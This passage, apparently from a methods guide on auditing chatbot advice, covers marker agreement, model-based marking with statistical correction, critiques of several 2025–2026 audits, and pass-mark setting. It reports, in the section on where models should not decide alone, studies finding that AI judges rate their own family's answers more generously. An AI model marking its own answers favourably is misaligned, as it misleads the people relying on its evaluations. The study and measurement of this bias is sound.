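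Markers can also agree while using a scale badly. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate online comments for hateful content. On a question about violence, the models' alpha was a fairly high 0.758. But the step thresholds for the five ratings were out of order, so a higher rating didn't reliably mean a more violent comment.

The auditor needs an outside check to find shared errors, such as the one on 30 agreed marks in the plan for six experts. Even if that check finds no mistakes, the true rate of shared errors could be as high as about 10%. For answers about drug doses, the auditor should check more than 30 marks.

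### Disagreement that readers need to see

Averaging can hide disagreement among experts. If four advisers score an answer 5, 5, 1 and 1, its average is 3, the same as if all four had scored it 3. In the first case, two advisers think the advice is excellent and two think it is poor. A saver would want to know that, especially if the advisers disagree about how much risk to take.

Rasch measurement can help find these answers. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied how people and language models rated 1,600 news summaries. They compared each rating with the one the Rasch model predicted from the summary's quality, the rater's severity and the criterion. A large difference shows that something else affected the rating. The summaries with large differences were often not the same for people and language models, even where the two broadly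 agreed about quality.

An auditor can list the answers with the largest differences between markers and ask the markers to explain their marks. Some differences will come from slips or gaps in the marking guide, which the auditor can correct. For answers that remain disputed, the auditor should publish the split and a short explanation of each side.

The auditor can show how much these disputes affect the headline error rate by calculating it twice, first counting the disputed answers as sound and then as errors. Suppose the experts agree that nine of chatbot X's 60 answers contain a serious error, and can't agree about another three. X's error rate is 15% by the first calculation and 20% by the second. If chatbot Y has 11 agreed errors in 60 answers and no disputed ones, its rate is about 18%, so whether X or Y looks safer depends on how the auditor counts X's three disputed answers.

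## Letting a language model do some of the marking

The six experts in the earlier plan need about 266 hours to mark 300 answers. By the time they finish, the companies may have updated the chatbots, and the results would then describe versions that nobody can use any more. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, consider human review of thousands of medical answers unworkable because it costs too much and takes too long. Language models are far cheaper. Sunkavalli paid roughly $460 to send about 110,000 requests, nearly all of them for marks, to the 12 models in the essay study.

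### What exams have allowed

The US accountancy exum used a computer program to score written work years before ChatGPT (2022). By 2016, as Albanese reported, people marked these answers only if a candidate's score was close to the pass mark. Journal of Accountancy's *How the CPA Exam is scored* (2017) adds that the program's developers had calibrated it against marks from trained accountants, and that people also re-marked a random 5% of the answers it scored. The random sample showed how well the program marked overall, while marking by people near the pass mark protected candidates whose results a small error could change. The written tasks made up only 15% of the score in one of the exam's four sections, which limited the damage a bad mark could do.

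The accountancy exam dropped its written tasks in 2024, according to the Miami Herald. Human markers still grade the NextGen bar exam. Ofqual (2026), the exams regulator in England, restated that using AI as the only way to decide a student's mark breaks its rules. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. The rule still allows a model to check a human marker's work. RM, which sells exam technology, reports that Ofqual is reviewing its approach.

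### Checking models the way exam boards check people

Researchers usually test a language model's marking by measuring how well it agrees with people's marking, as OpenAI did with GDPval's automated marker. Three studies from 2026 also checked models for the faults that exam boards look for in human markers.

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting any marks, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Twelve models marked 977 Brazilian student essays three times each, and 11 of them also marked 1,400 essays in English. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks on a 1,000-point scale, and the strictest averaged 189 points below them. Correlation ignores differences in strictness, so it doesn't show this 219-point spread, and every model's marks had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56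 with the human marks.

People who have trained together differ much less than models do. On the English essays, the two human markers' average marks never differed by more than 1% of the scale. The gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the set of essays.

These differences matter most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, one of the strictest models failed 56% of all the essays when their human marks were high enough to pass. Sunkavalli then adjusted the model's marks by its average gap from the human marks on 100 essays. This cut the wrongful fails to 10% of all essays, but 16% were now wrongful passes, so about a quarter still got the wrong result. These rates are approximate because the human marks, which came from websites that correct practice essays, also contain errors.

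One adjustment can't fully correct a model's marks, partly because its severity may depend on the quality of the answer. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models marked strong essays more harshly than weak ones. An auditor should therefore check the gap between the model's marks and the expert's separately for good and bad answers.

Sunkavalli also tested for the halo effect, in which a marker's overall impression influences the marks for separate criteria. The planned comparison suggested that models might be more prone to it than people, but a later check in which both marked the same essays found no good evidence of this. Asking the model to mark each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the effect, and an auditor can easily do the same.

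Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine models with more than 11,000 people who had answered the same ten questions about online comments. The models and the people ranked the comments by hatefulness in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. However, all nine models were more likely than the typical person to rate a comment as hateful. They were also less likely to agree with some of the most serious descriptions. For example, 65% of people said that one comment dehumanised its target, but only two of the nine models did.

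Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models clearly less likely to rate a comment as more hateful. Severity also varied with the group a comment was about, with statistically significant differences in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. A model marking answers in a sector audit might similarly be too strict on tax and too lenient on pensions, so an average over both fields could hide two large errors.

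In their study of news summaries, Cong and colleagues treated a rating as hard if the marks were far from the Rasch model's predictions. The eight people's estimates of quality correlated with those of the 17 small open models at 0.37, but their estimates of difficulty correlated at only 0.09. With only the human experts and the seven largest models, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality and stayed at 0.09 for difficulty.

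The models had the most trouble judging whether the original article supported the summary. About 75% of these ratings counted as hard for the models, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, 35% counted as hard for the models and 57% for people. An auditor who sends experts only the answers on which several models disagree could therefore miss many answers that the experts would disagree about.

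None of these studies tested expert advice. Essays resemble it most in form, because they are long and markers score them on several criteria, but an essay marker rarely has to know whether a tax rule is still in force. Rating hate speech depends on opinions about tone and offence, so it is more like judging whether an answer is reassuring than whether a dose is right. Checking a summary against an article is the most similar task, but the models in that study were much smaller than those an auditor would probably use.

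An auditor can copy the checks but shouldn't reuse the numbers. In Sunkavalli's study, some models' severity changed considerably just because they gave the same essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones.

### How GPT-4.1 marked Google's health answers

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions from HealthBench into Google over three days in September 2026 and collected 3,474 usable overviews. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to mark the overviews against 41,180 criteria written by physicians, with a separate request for each criterion. At a minute per criterion, a physician would have needed nearly 700 hours to do this marking.

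No physician marked any of the overviews. To check GPT-4.1's marking, the researchers had it mark 3,000 random examples from the chatbot answers that physicians had already marked for HealthBench. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the agreement on "met" and the agreement on "not met". Both are calculated in the same way as the two advisers' agreement on errors. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against each other.

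GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, but neither figure is high. The two advisers who agreed on only 44% of serious errors would score 0.69.

The check also covered only HealthBench's 34 general criteria. About 85% of the criteria in the study each applied to only one question, and the researchers did not compare GPT-4.1's marking with physicians' on these. The overviews earned 84% of the available points on the general criteria but only 38% over all criteria, so the low overall score comes mostly from the unchecked criteria.

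The overviews scored 54% for accuracy and 22% for completeness. They lost most of their accuracy points for omissions rather than false statements. But for 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and GPT-4.1 found that 22% of the overviews for those questions made one. One such claim was that blood levels should be checked every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days.

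The physicians wrote their criteria for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than the overviews' average of 283 words. This probably explains some of the low score for completeness. Agnoli and colleagues recommend treating their figures as relative comparisons rather than absolute measures of quality. If physicians had marked a random sample of the overviews, the researchers could have estimated how far GPT-4.1's marks were from the physicians' and corrected the score.

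### Correcting the model's marks with a sample from experts

Suppose that a model marks 2,000 answers and finds 70% of them correct. Experts then mark a random 200 of the same answers without seeing the model's marks. On those 200, the model finds 71% correct and the experts find 62%, so the model is nine points too generous. The auditor subtracts this gap from the first figure:

corrected estimate = 70 − (71 − 62) = 61%

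This method, called prediction-powered inference, assumes that the gap on the 200 answers is representative of the gap on the other 1,800, so the auditor has to choose the 200 at random. If the experts mark only easy questions, on which the model is two points too generous, the estimate will be 68%. Choosing answers that look suspicious would also bias the estimate. The auditor can still send suspicious answers to experts, but should leave them out of this calculation unless they were drawn at random.

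Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for the uncertainty. It depends on how often the model and the experts disagree, as well as on the average gap. The individual marks might look like this:

| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: correct | 115 | 27 | 142 |
| Model: wrong | 9 | 49 | 58 |
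| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m)

Here p is the share of answers that the model marks as correct (0.70), and n is the number that only the model marked (1,800). For the m = 200 answers that both the model and the experts marked, d is the share on which they disagree (36/200, or 0.18) and b is the average gap between their marks (0.09). The margin is 6.1 points, so the true figure is probably between 55% and 67%.

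The model's other errors matter more here than its generosity because they make its marking erratic, and the auditor can subtract only a steady bias. If the model had always disagreed with the experts in the same direction, there would have been 18 disagreements instead of 36, and the margin would have been 4.5 points.

The auditor can also give the model's marks less weight if they are a poor guide to the experts' marks. Chen and colleagues show how to calculate the best weight, which is about 0.6 in this example. The table compares the options:

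| Marks used | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model only, 2,000 answers | 70% | 2.0 points, ignoring the model's bias |
| Experts only, 200 answers | 62% | 6.7 points |
| Both, with simple subtraction | 61% | 6.1 points |
| Both, with the best weight | 61% | 5.5 points |

The model's own figure has the narrowest range, 68% to 72%, but that range doesn't include any of the other estimates. Adding the model's marks with the best weight narrows the experts' margin by about a fifth, as much as having experts mark another 100 answers would. At 15 minutes an answer, that saves 25 hours of expert marking. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a similar gain in a real case. The model marker there was off by about 13 points, but the corrected estimate had a range 16% to 20% narrower than the one from human marks alone.

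For an audit of only 300 answers, experts might as well mark them all. A model marker is more useful when there are thousands of answers, or when the auditor wants to repeat the test each time a company updates its chatbot. Experts need to mark a new random sample for each repeat, because the model may mark the new version's answers more leniently than the old version's.

The correction is less reliable with very few expert marks and can do worse than using those marks alone, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 answers marked by both the experts and the model. In this example, 15 such answers would still leave a margin of about 21 points.

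The auditor also has to correct each chatbot's score separately, in case the model marks one more leniently than another. If the 2,000 answers came equally from five chatbots, the experts would mark only about 40 from each, and simple subtraction would leave a margin of about 14 points on each chatbot's score. The formula treats the answers as independent, so an auditor with several answers to each question should draw whole questions at random, as with kappa. The method also treats the experts' marks as correct, so any mistake the experts share will remain in the corrected score.

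Agnoli and colleagues made a correction of this kind to another part of their study. They used a model called HallOumi to check whether the pages that an overview cited supported its statements. It found support for 47.1% of 12,175 statements, with a margin of about one point. Two people then checked 100 statements between them. HallOumi recognised 51 of the 67 that they considered supported (76.1%) and 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported (90.9%). The researchers used an older formula, which works from these two rates:

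corrected rate = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 56.7%

The 95% range runs from 45% to 69%, which is far wider than the original margin suggested. Simple subtraction would have given about 60%, because HallOumi found support for 54 of the 100 statements and the people found support for 67.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, subtraction gives a smaller margin than the older formula. However, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that its own correction can handle a checked sample that differs from the rest of the answers. With the older formula, the sample can contain a different mix of good and bad answers, as long as the model recognises each kind as well in the sample as in the rest.

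### Where the model should not decide alone

A corrected average can be accurate even though many individual marks are wrong. In the example above, the model and the experts disagreed on 36 of the 200 answers, and the correction doesn't show which of the other 1,800 have the wrong mark. The model's mark therefore shouldn't be final for any single answer that matters, such as one an auditor plans to publish as an example of dangerous advice.

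Experts should also mark every answer to a question where a mistake could cause serious harm, even if the model passed it, because Farrow and colleagues found that a model can miss such mistakes. If a chatbot's total is close to the pass mark, the auditor can have experts mark a further random sample of its answers, much as was done for borderline candidates in the accountancy exam.

Experts are also needed where professionals may disagree, because nearly all the models may take the same side, as they did in the Thai bar study.

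As with the chatbots, the auditor should record a model marker's exact version and keep a fixed set of answers to test it with. In Sunkavalli's study, marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was enough to detect four of the five changes in severity. Detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays.

A model is an especially poor choice to judge answers from its own family, meaning models from the same company. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from US doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. Because these rankings are of the same answer, better writing or medicine can't explain the gap. All eight models favoured their own answers, with or without a list of criteria, and revealing the names slightly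 reduced the effect.

Language models can favour their own answers even when the marking criteria are precise. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to mark it as a pass if they had written it. On HealthBench, self-preference changed scores by up to ten points. Using several models as markers reduced the bias but did not remove it.

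An auditor who tests chatbots from all the leading companies may struggle to find a capable model from another company to mark the answers. Using only rivals' models to mark each chatbot would give each one a different set of markers, and some sets may be stricter than others. It is safer to use the same models for every chatbot, have experts mark a random sample of each one's answers, and adjust each chatbot's score by the gap between the models' marks and the experts'. If a model marks its own company's chatbot too generously, that chatbot's gap will be larger and the adjustment will remove the extra points.

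## Judging published audits of news, consumer, finance and health answers

Published audits usually come with a headline percentage, a few striking mistakes and a short note on the method. Seven questions about the method cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Where did the questions come from, and how many times did the auditor ask each one?
2. Who marked the answers, and do they work in that field?
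3. Did the markers know which chatbot wrote each answer?
4. Did two people mark each answer independently?
5. How closely did the markers agree?
6. How did the auditor turn the marks into the headline figure?
7. Who paid for the audit, and what would they gain from a good or bad result?

Researchers who study chatbots' health advice have a longer checklist, with 12 items and 39 sub-items, which the CHART Collaborative, an international group, set out in *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025). According to the completed form in *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, researchers have to state how they chose the sample size, how many people judged the answers, who those people were, and whether they knew which chatbot they were judging. Researchers also have to provide every answer.

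An auditor may have taken a precaution without reporting it. An omission from a press release is even weaker evidence that a precaution was skipped, because the full paper may have the details. Readers can sometimes work out what was done from the published figures. In the 2025 Which? test, five tools answered 40 questions each and a sixth answered 28, for a total of 228. Which? reviewed 228 answers, so it can't have scored more than one answer per question from any tool. But its account doesn't show whether one expert or two marked each answer, so a reader who needs to know will have to ask.

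### The broadcasters' study of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. One broadcaster did so in two languages, so each assistant received each question 23 times, in 14 languages overall. The 271 journalists who took part judged 2,709 answers to these questions and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

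The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The project team chose the ones on which the most broadcasters had published something, without looking for hard ones. Because it had to choose well in advance, few of the questions were about stories that were still changing quickly. The EBU notes that assistants are known to struggle with such stories, so the error rate for breaking news could be higher than 45%.

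Two conditions differed from ordinary use. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few people would type. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks while they collected the answers. This gave the assistants better material than usual, but also more chances to misreport it.

The marking had several good features. The team hid the assistants' names and briefed the journalists with videos, written definitions and examples of the difference between "some" issues and "significant" ones. For accuracy, an issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Each answer was dated, and the journalists judged it by the facts on that day. However, the account of the method mentions no double marking and gives no figure for agreement between markers. Each journalist marked only about 11 answers on average,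 too few to show which journalists were strict. Each broadcaster used its own journalists as markers, so a difference between two countries could come from the newsrooms' standards rather than the assistants.

After the marking, each broadcaster's project team checked every significant issue its journalists had reported, to confirm that the evidence was clear and the category was right. The central team then reviewed the data again. The first check could remove false alarms, but the EBU does not describe a search for missed errors among the other answers, so this may be the one-sided checking that biases some exam results. About 1,490 answers had no significant issue recorded. If the journalists missed one in 5% of these, and every other mark was right, the true share of answers with a significant issue would be 48% instead of 45%.

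The journalists were often judging how an assistant had used their own employer's work. They are well placed to do this because they can find the original article and may know the story, but they may also be harsher when their employer's reputation is involved. They reported a significant problem with factual accuracy in 464 answers, and in 288 of these (62%) they said the assistant had misreported their employer's content. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result. In the foreword, executives from the BBC and the EBU ask for more control over how AI companies use publishers' work and warn that AI answers are drawing readers away. Journalists from a different broadcaster could have re-marked some of the 288 answers to check for bias.

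An answer counted towards the 45% if it had a significant issue on any criterion, and a lack of direct links to sources was enough. The EBU's counts show how much this rule affects the ranking:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
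| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, but the fewest significant problems with factual accuracy. It was the worst of the four assistants at direct quotes, which the journalists rated separately, with a significant issue in 59 of its 290 answers that contained quotes. The 76% matters to anyone who wants to check an answer against its sources, but it doesn't mean that three-quarters of Gemini's answers were false. Across all four assistants, 20% of answers had a significant problem with facts or quotes.

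In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. This suggests that the assistants are improving, but the later questions also included fewer fast-moving stories, which would lower the rate even if the assistants had stayed the same.

The study is strong evidence that serious problems were common across many countries and languages in mid-2025, but weaker evidence for the exact rate. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

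### The two Which? tests

The first Which? test, in September 2025, covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Experts, including staff from the organisation's money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility meant giving clear warnings, such as advice to see a doctor first. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT on 64%.

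Which? collected the answers carefully, using a UK internet connection and resetting a virtual computer to the same clean state between runs. It does not say whether the experts knew which tool they were marking, how closely they agreed, or how it weighted each criterion.

The sixth tool, Google's AI Overviews, answered only 28 of the 40 questions. Which? adjusted the tool's score in proportion and describes the result, 70%, as comparable with the others. The scores are comparable only if the 12 unanswered questions were about as hard as the other 28. AI Overviews finished one point ahead of Gemini and one behind Perplexity, so even a small difference in difficulty could have changed its place. Comparing all six tools on the 28 questions they all answered would have avoided this problem.

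In 2026, Which? tested the free versions of five tools on 15 money questions chosen from popular searches. Gemini came first with 68%, followed by Copilot with 66%, AI Overviews with 63%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity with 60% each. Josh Wilson, the data journalist who ran the test, said in the Which? podcast *Can AI replace financial advice?* that experts marked the answers in their own fields, such as pensions or savings.

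This matches markers to subjects well. If each expert marked all five tools on a topic, as Wilson's description suggests, it also makes the ranking fairer, because a strict expert would lower every tool's marks. Comparisons between topics are less reliable. The tools scored highest on paying off debt, equity release and the state pension, perhaps because the answers are easy to find online, as Which? suggests, but the experts on those topics may also have been more lenient.

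Each answer got up to 20 marks for each of five criteria: accuracy, honesty, relevance and usefulness, clarity and context, and ethical responsibility. An answer with no marks for accuracy could still score 80 out of 100. The equal weights also affect the gaps between tools. Gemini beat Perplexity by about nine points, and half of that lead came from ethical responsibility, where Gemini scored 69% and Perplexity 47%. Their accuracy scores were closer, at 67% and 58%.

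Google objected that 15 queries are "not a representative sample size". The questions represent popular searches reasonably well, because Which? chose them on that basis. But Google is right that 15 is a small number. The standard error of an average over so few questions is large enough that another 15 could easily reverse the two-point gap between Gemini and Copilot. Google also complained that it had not seen the searches or the answers. Publishing all 75 answers would let anyone, including Google, check the marks.

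The mistakes that Which? found matter despite the small sample. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist and sent people to the Pensions Advisory Service, which has closed. Copilot and AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Wilson argues that even if only one user in 10 or 20 gets such an answer, many people could be harmed, because so many use these tools.

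That is a good reason to publish the mistakes, but a single run can't show how common each one is. If every answer had a 5% chance of containing a serious fabrication, Which? would expect to find about four among its 75 answers, and would probably find them in different answers if it asked all the questions again. Each example proves that the error can happen, but readers need repeated runs to conclude that one tool makes it more often than another.

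OpenAI told Which? that ChatGPT gave different results in OpenAI's own tests with web search turned on. Both organisations could be right, because the model, its settings and chance all affect the answers. OpenAI's statement includes none of the answers from its tests, so readers can't tell whether they were better or just different. ChatGPT's answers to Which? sometimes linked to Reddit or cited US websites, so it was probably searching the web for at least some questions. Asking the disputed questions ten times with search on and ten times with it off would show how much the setting matters.

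Wilson also deliberately left the user's country out of a question about travel insurance. ChatGPT and Gemini described a rule about medical history that would not apply to a British customer. The question is realistic, since people forget to mention where they live, but it measures something different from the other questions and should be scored separately.

Perplexity came first in 2025 and joint last in 2026. That doesn't show it got worse, because the questions, the criteria and probably the models had all changed. Some of the marking is also out of date. In 2026, Which? praised Copilot for mentioning a planned ISA cut that the government has since dropped.

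Which? has its own interest in the results, because it sells money guidance for £49 a year and presented the 2026 test as a contest between chatbots and its journalists. But readers can easily check the errors it lists without trusting its scores. Together, the tests show that popular tools made costly mistakes on ordinary questions, but they don't reliably show which of the closely ranked tools is best.

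### Saturn's finding that models fail 57% of the time

Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advisers, tested 18 AI models for *Artificial Authority* (2026), published in September. It asked each model 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax and debt, and repeated each question five times in all (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). One model had been retired, and the other 17 passed 43% of the time on average. The best, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning turned on, passed 61% of the time. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.

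To pass, an answer had to include every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Most failures were therefore omissions:

| Reason for failing | Share of failures | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in a way the other categories didn't cover | 37.1% | 21% |
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Included an invented rule | 6.1% | 3% |
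| Relied on outdated regulation | 2.3% | 1% |
| Other reasons, which Randall doesn't list | 36.1% | 21% |

If Saturn gave each failure one main reason, between 5% and 25% of all answers failed because they contained something false, and the rest of the 57% that failed left something out. Leaving out a tax deadline can be as expensive as getting it wrong, but most people wouldn't call an omission a wrong answer. Professional Adviser's headline, *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026), describes both kinds of failure as inaccurate.

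The all-pass rule also makes it hard to interpret the gap between easy and hard questions. The models passed 54% of the easiest questions and 12% of the hardest, which had several parts. A model that gets each element right 81% of the time would pass 53% of questions with three required elements and 12% of those with ten, even if the elements were equally difficult. Saturn could separate the effect of harder elements from the effect of more elements by publishing the average share of elements that each model got right.

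A pass rate for human advisers would help too. Neither Saturn's summary nor Randall's article includes one, and experts don't always do well under strict rules, as the physicians' low scores in ClinConsensus showed.

Saturn says in its summary that a "domain team" tested the models, but not whether people or software marked the answers. At two minutes each, marking the more than 10,000 answers by hand would have taken over 330 hours. A team could manage that, but might prefer to use a language model. If a model did the marking, Saturn should name it, since it may have favoured answers from models in its own family. Saturn sends the full report to people who fill in a form, and anyone who wants to rely on the 43% figure should look there for who or what marked the answers, the agreement figures and the marking guide.

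Saturn has more than 750 advice firms as customers, and the finding that consumers can't rely on general chatbots suits both Saturn and those firms. The company also enters a policy debate in its summary, where it asks whether replacing "excessive regulation" with guardrails on AI would help more people get advice.

Even so, this is the most up-to-date audit and the only one that repeated the same question under the same conditions. It supports the narrower claim that in 2026 even the best models often left out something that Saturn considers essential. Its comparison of free and paid models is also useful if the marker treated both alike.

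### A fifth of health answers "highly problematic"

In June 2026, Houston wrote in The Irish Times that a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic" (*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*). The figure comes from *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), a BMJ Open paper by Nicholas Tiller and six colleagues.

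The answers date from February 2025, 16 months earlier. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the models as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 (in Meta AI), Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. The last dates from November 2022, so it was already more than two years old when the answers were collected. The result is now mainly of historical interest, although people were still reading it as news in the summer of 2026.

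Each chatbot answered 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, for a total of 250 answers. Two experts in each field rated them. According to the BMJ Group press release *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance. The experts rated 30% of the answers "somewhat problematic" and 19.6% "highly problematic". The press release has no figure for the experts' agreement and doesn't mention whether they knew which chatbot they were rating.

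Tiller and colleagues designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation. Some look like ordinary searches, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?", while others invite a doubtful recommendation, such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?" Jeukendrup, a co-author of the paper, defends this approach in *When AI gets health questions wrong*. He points out that people's questions reflect their fears, the headlines they have read and what they already believe, so a test with only neutral questions would miss real risks. This is a good reason to include leading questions, but it doesn't show how often people ask them. The researchers accept that their approach may have exaggerated how common bad answers are.

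The results depended heavily on the form of the question. Open questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced the other nine. The press release doesn't say how many questions were open, but if half were, about 32% of the answers to open questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed ones. With mostly closed questions, the overall rate for the same chatbots could have been below 10%.

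The press release also contains a figure that is probably wrong. It says that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That would leave only 20 such answers for the other four chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that overall quality did not differ significantly between the five. The 29 probably includes Grok's "somewhat problematic" answers.

This audit shows that early-2025 chatbots often failed to resist misleading questions, especially open-ended ones about nutrition, stem cells and sport, but we can't infer from it how often ordinary health questions get dangerous answers.

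*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, a study of diabetic nerve pain, comes closer to ordinary use and reports more about its marking. Researchers put 60 patient questions to five chatbots, once each, and five reviewers independently judged the 300 answers. The reviewers' agreement on safety was very high (kappa 0.87), compared with a kappa of about 0.36 for the physicians who judged HealthBench answers. The narrower subject may have helped, and so may the marking guide, which listed six elements from medical guidelines for each question. An audit that covers many fields will probably find such agreement harder to reach, but it can still report how far its reviewers agreed.

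### Why the headline figures can't be compared

The EBU's 45% and Saturn's 57% count different things, so they don't show that chatbots are better at news than at money. Suppose a chatbot explains correctly how to claim a tax refund but leaves out the deadline and gives no links. The missing links alone would probably make the answer bad under the EBU's rule, and the missing deadline would make it fail under Saturn's. A Which? expert might give it 75 out of 100. It might not be problematic under the health audit's definition, since following it would do little harm if the deadline was far away.

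The choice of questions matters as much as the scoring rule. The EBU and Which? mostly used popular searches, Saturn included complicated cases with several interacting tax rules, and Tiller and colleagues wrote questions to stress-test chatbots. Even the two sets of money results from 2026 can't be combined. ChatGPT's 60% from Which? is an average mark and the free models' 37% in Saturn's test is a pass rate, so the same answers could produce both numbers.

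Even if everything else matched, the difference in dates would make a comparison unreliable. The health answers are from February 2025, Saturn published its results in September 2026, and the models changed a great deal in between. To compare sectors fairly, an auditor would have to test the same chatbot versions in the same month, choose each field's questions in the same way and apply one scoring rule. Even then, the markers in one field might be stricter than those in another.

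Comparisons within one audit are safer, because every chatbot faced much the same questions and rules. In this table, "not reported" means the organisation's account of its method doesn't mention the point. Where the entry refers to a summary or press release, the full report may include the missing detail.

| | EBU and BBC | Which?, 2025 | Which?, 2026 | Saturn | Health audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
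| Date of answers | May–June 2025 | September 2025 | 2026 | 2026 | February 2025 |
| Questions | 30 popular news searches, asked by 22 broadcasters | 40 common questions in four fields, asked once | 15 popular money searches, apparently asked once | 121 money questions, asked five times | 50 questions designed to draw out misinformation, asked once |
| Markers | 271 journalists, often judging the use of their employers' work | In-house experts, including helpline staff | An in-house expert for each topic | Not stated in the summary | Two experts in each field |
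| Chatbots' names hidden | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not stated in the summary | Not stated in the press release |
| Two independent marks | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not stated in the summary | Two experts, but the press release doesn't state whether they worked separately |
| Agreement | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not stated in the summary | Not stated in the press release |
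| Scoring rule | One significant issue on any criterion counts against the answer | Combined marks on five criteria, weights not reported | Five criteria worth 20 marks each | Every required element must be present | Three categories, based on possible harm |
| Headline figure | 45% had a significant issue | Average scores of 55% to 71% | Average scores of 60% to 68% | 43% passed | 50% problematic, including 20% highly problematic |
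| Sponsor's interest | Publishers that compete with AI for readers | Sells consumer advice | Sells consumer advice | Sells AI to financial advisers | Funded by a university AI research centre, with no obvious commercial interest |
| Claim it supports best | Serious problems, especially with sources, were common across countries | Popular tools made costly mistakes on everyday questions | Free tools gave false and outdated information about money | Models often left out details that Saturn considers essential | Older chatbots often gave bad answers to leading questions |

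## Setting a pass mark and saying what a pass would mean

A reader who knows only that a chatbot scored 68% on money questions can't tell whether its advice is good enough to follow. Exam bodies settle that question with a pass mark. *Standard setting*, a comparison of methods used in medical schools, cites Kane's distinction between the standard, a level of ability, and the pass mark, a point on the score scale. Because scores contain error, someone can meet the standard and still miss the pass mark.

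A round number is the easiest pass mark to choose, but it ignores how hard the questions are. The Korean nursing licensing exam traditionally uses 60%. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams* (Yim and Shin, 2020), 16 nursing professors set pass marks of 74.4 and 76.8 for two mock exams. That doesn't prove that 60% is too low. According to *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, there is no "gold standard" for a pass mark, and the figure depends on the method and the experts, so an exam body can only defend how it reached its figure.

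### The Angoff method

In the Angoff method, named after the US test researcher William Angoff, experts imagine a barely competent candidate and estimate how that person would do on each question. In this invented example, three financial advisers estimate the chance that a barely competent adviser would meet each criterion in the marking guide for the £25,000 ISA question.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | Average | Expected points |
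|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the £20,000 limit | 2 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 1.9 |
| Tells the saver that £25,000 is too much | 2 | 90% | 80% | 100% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Suggests something to do with the other £5,000 | 2 | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Deals with when the saver will need the money | 2 | 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 1.4 |
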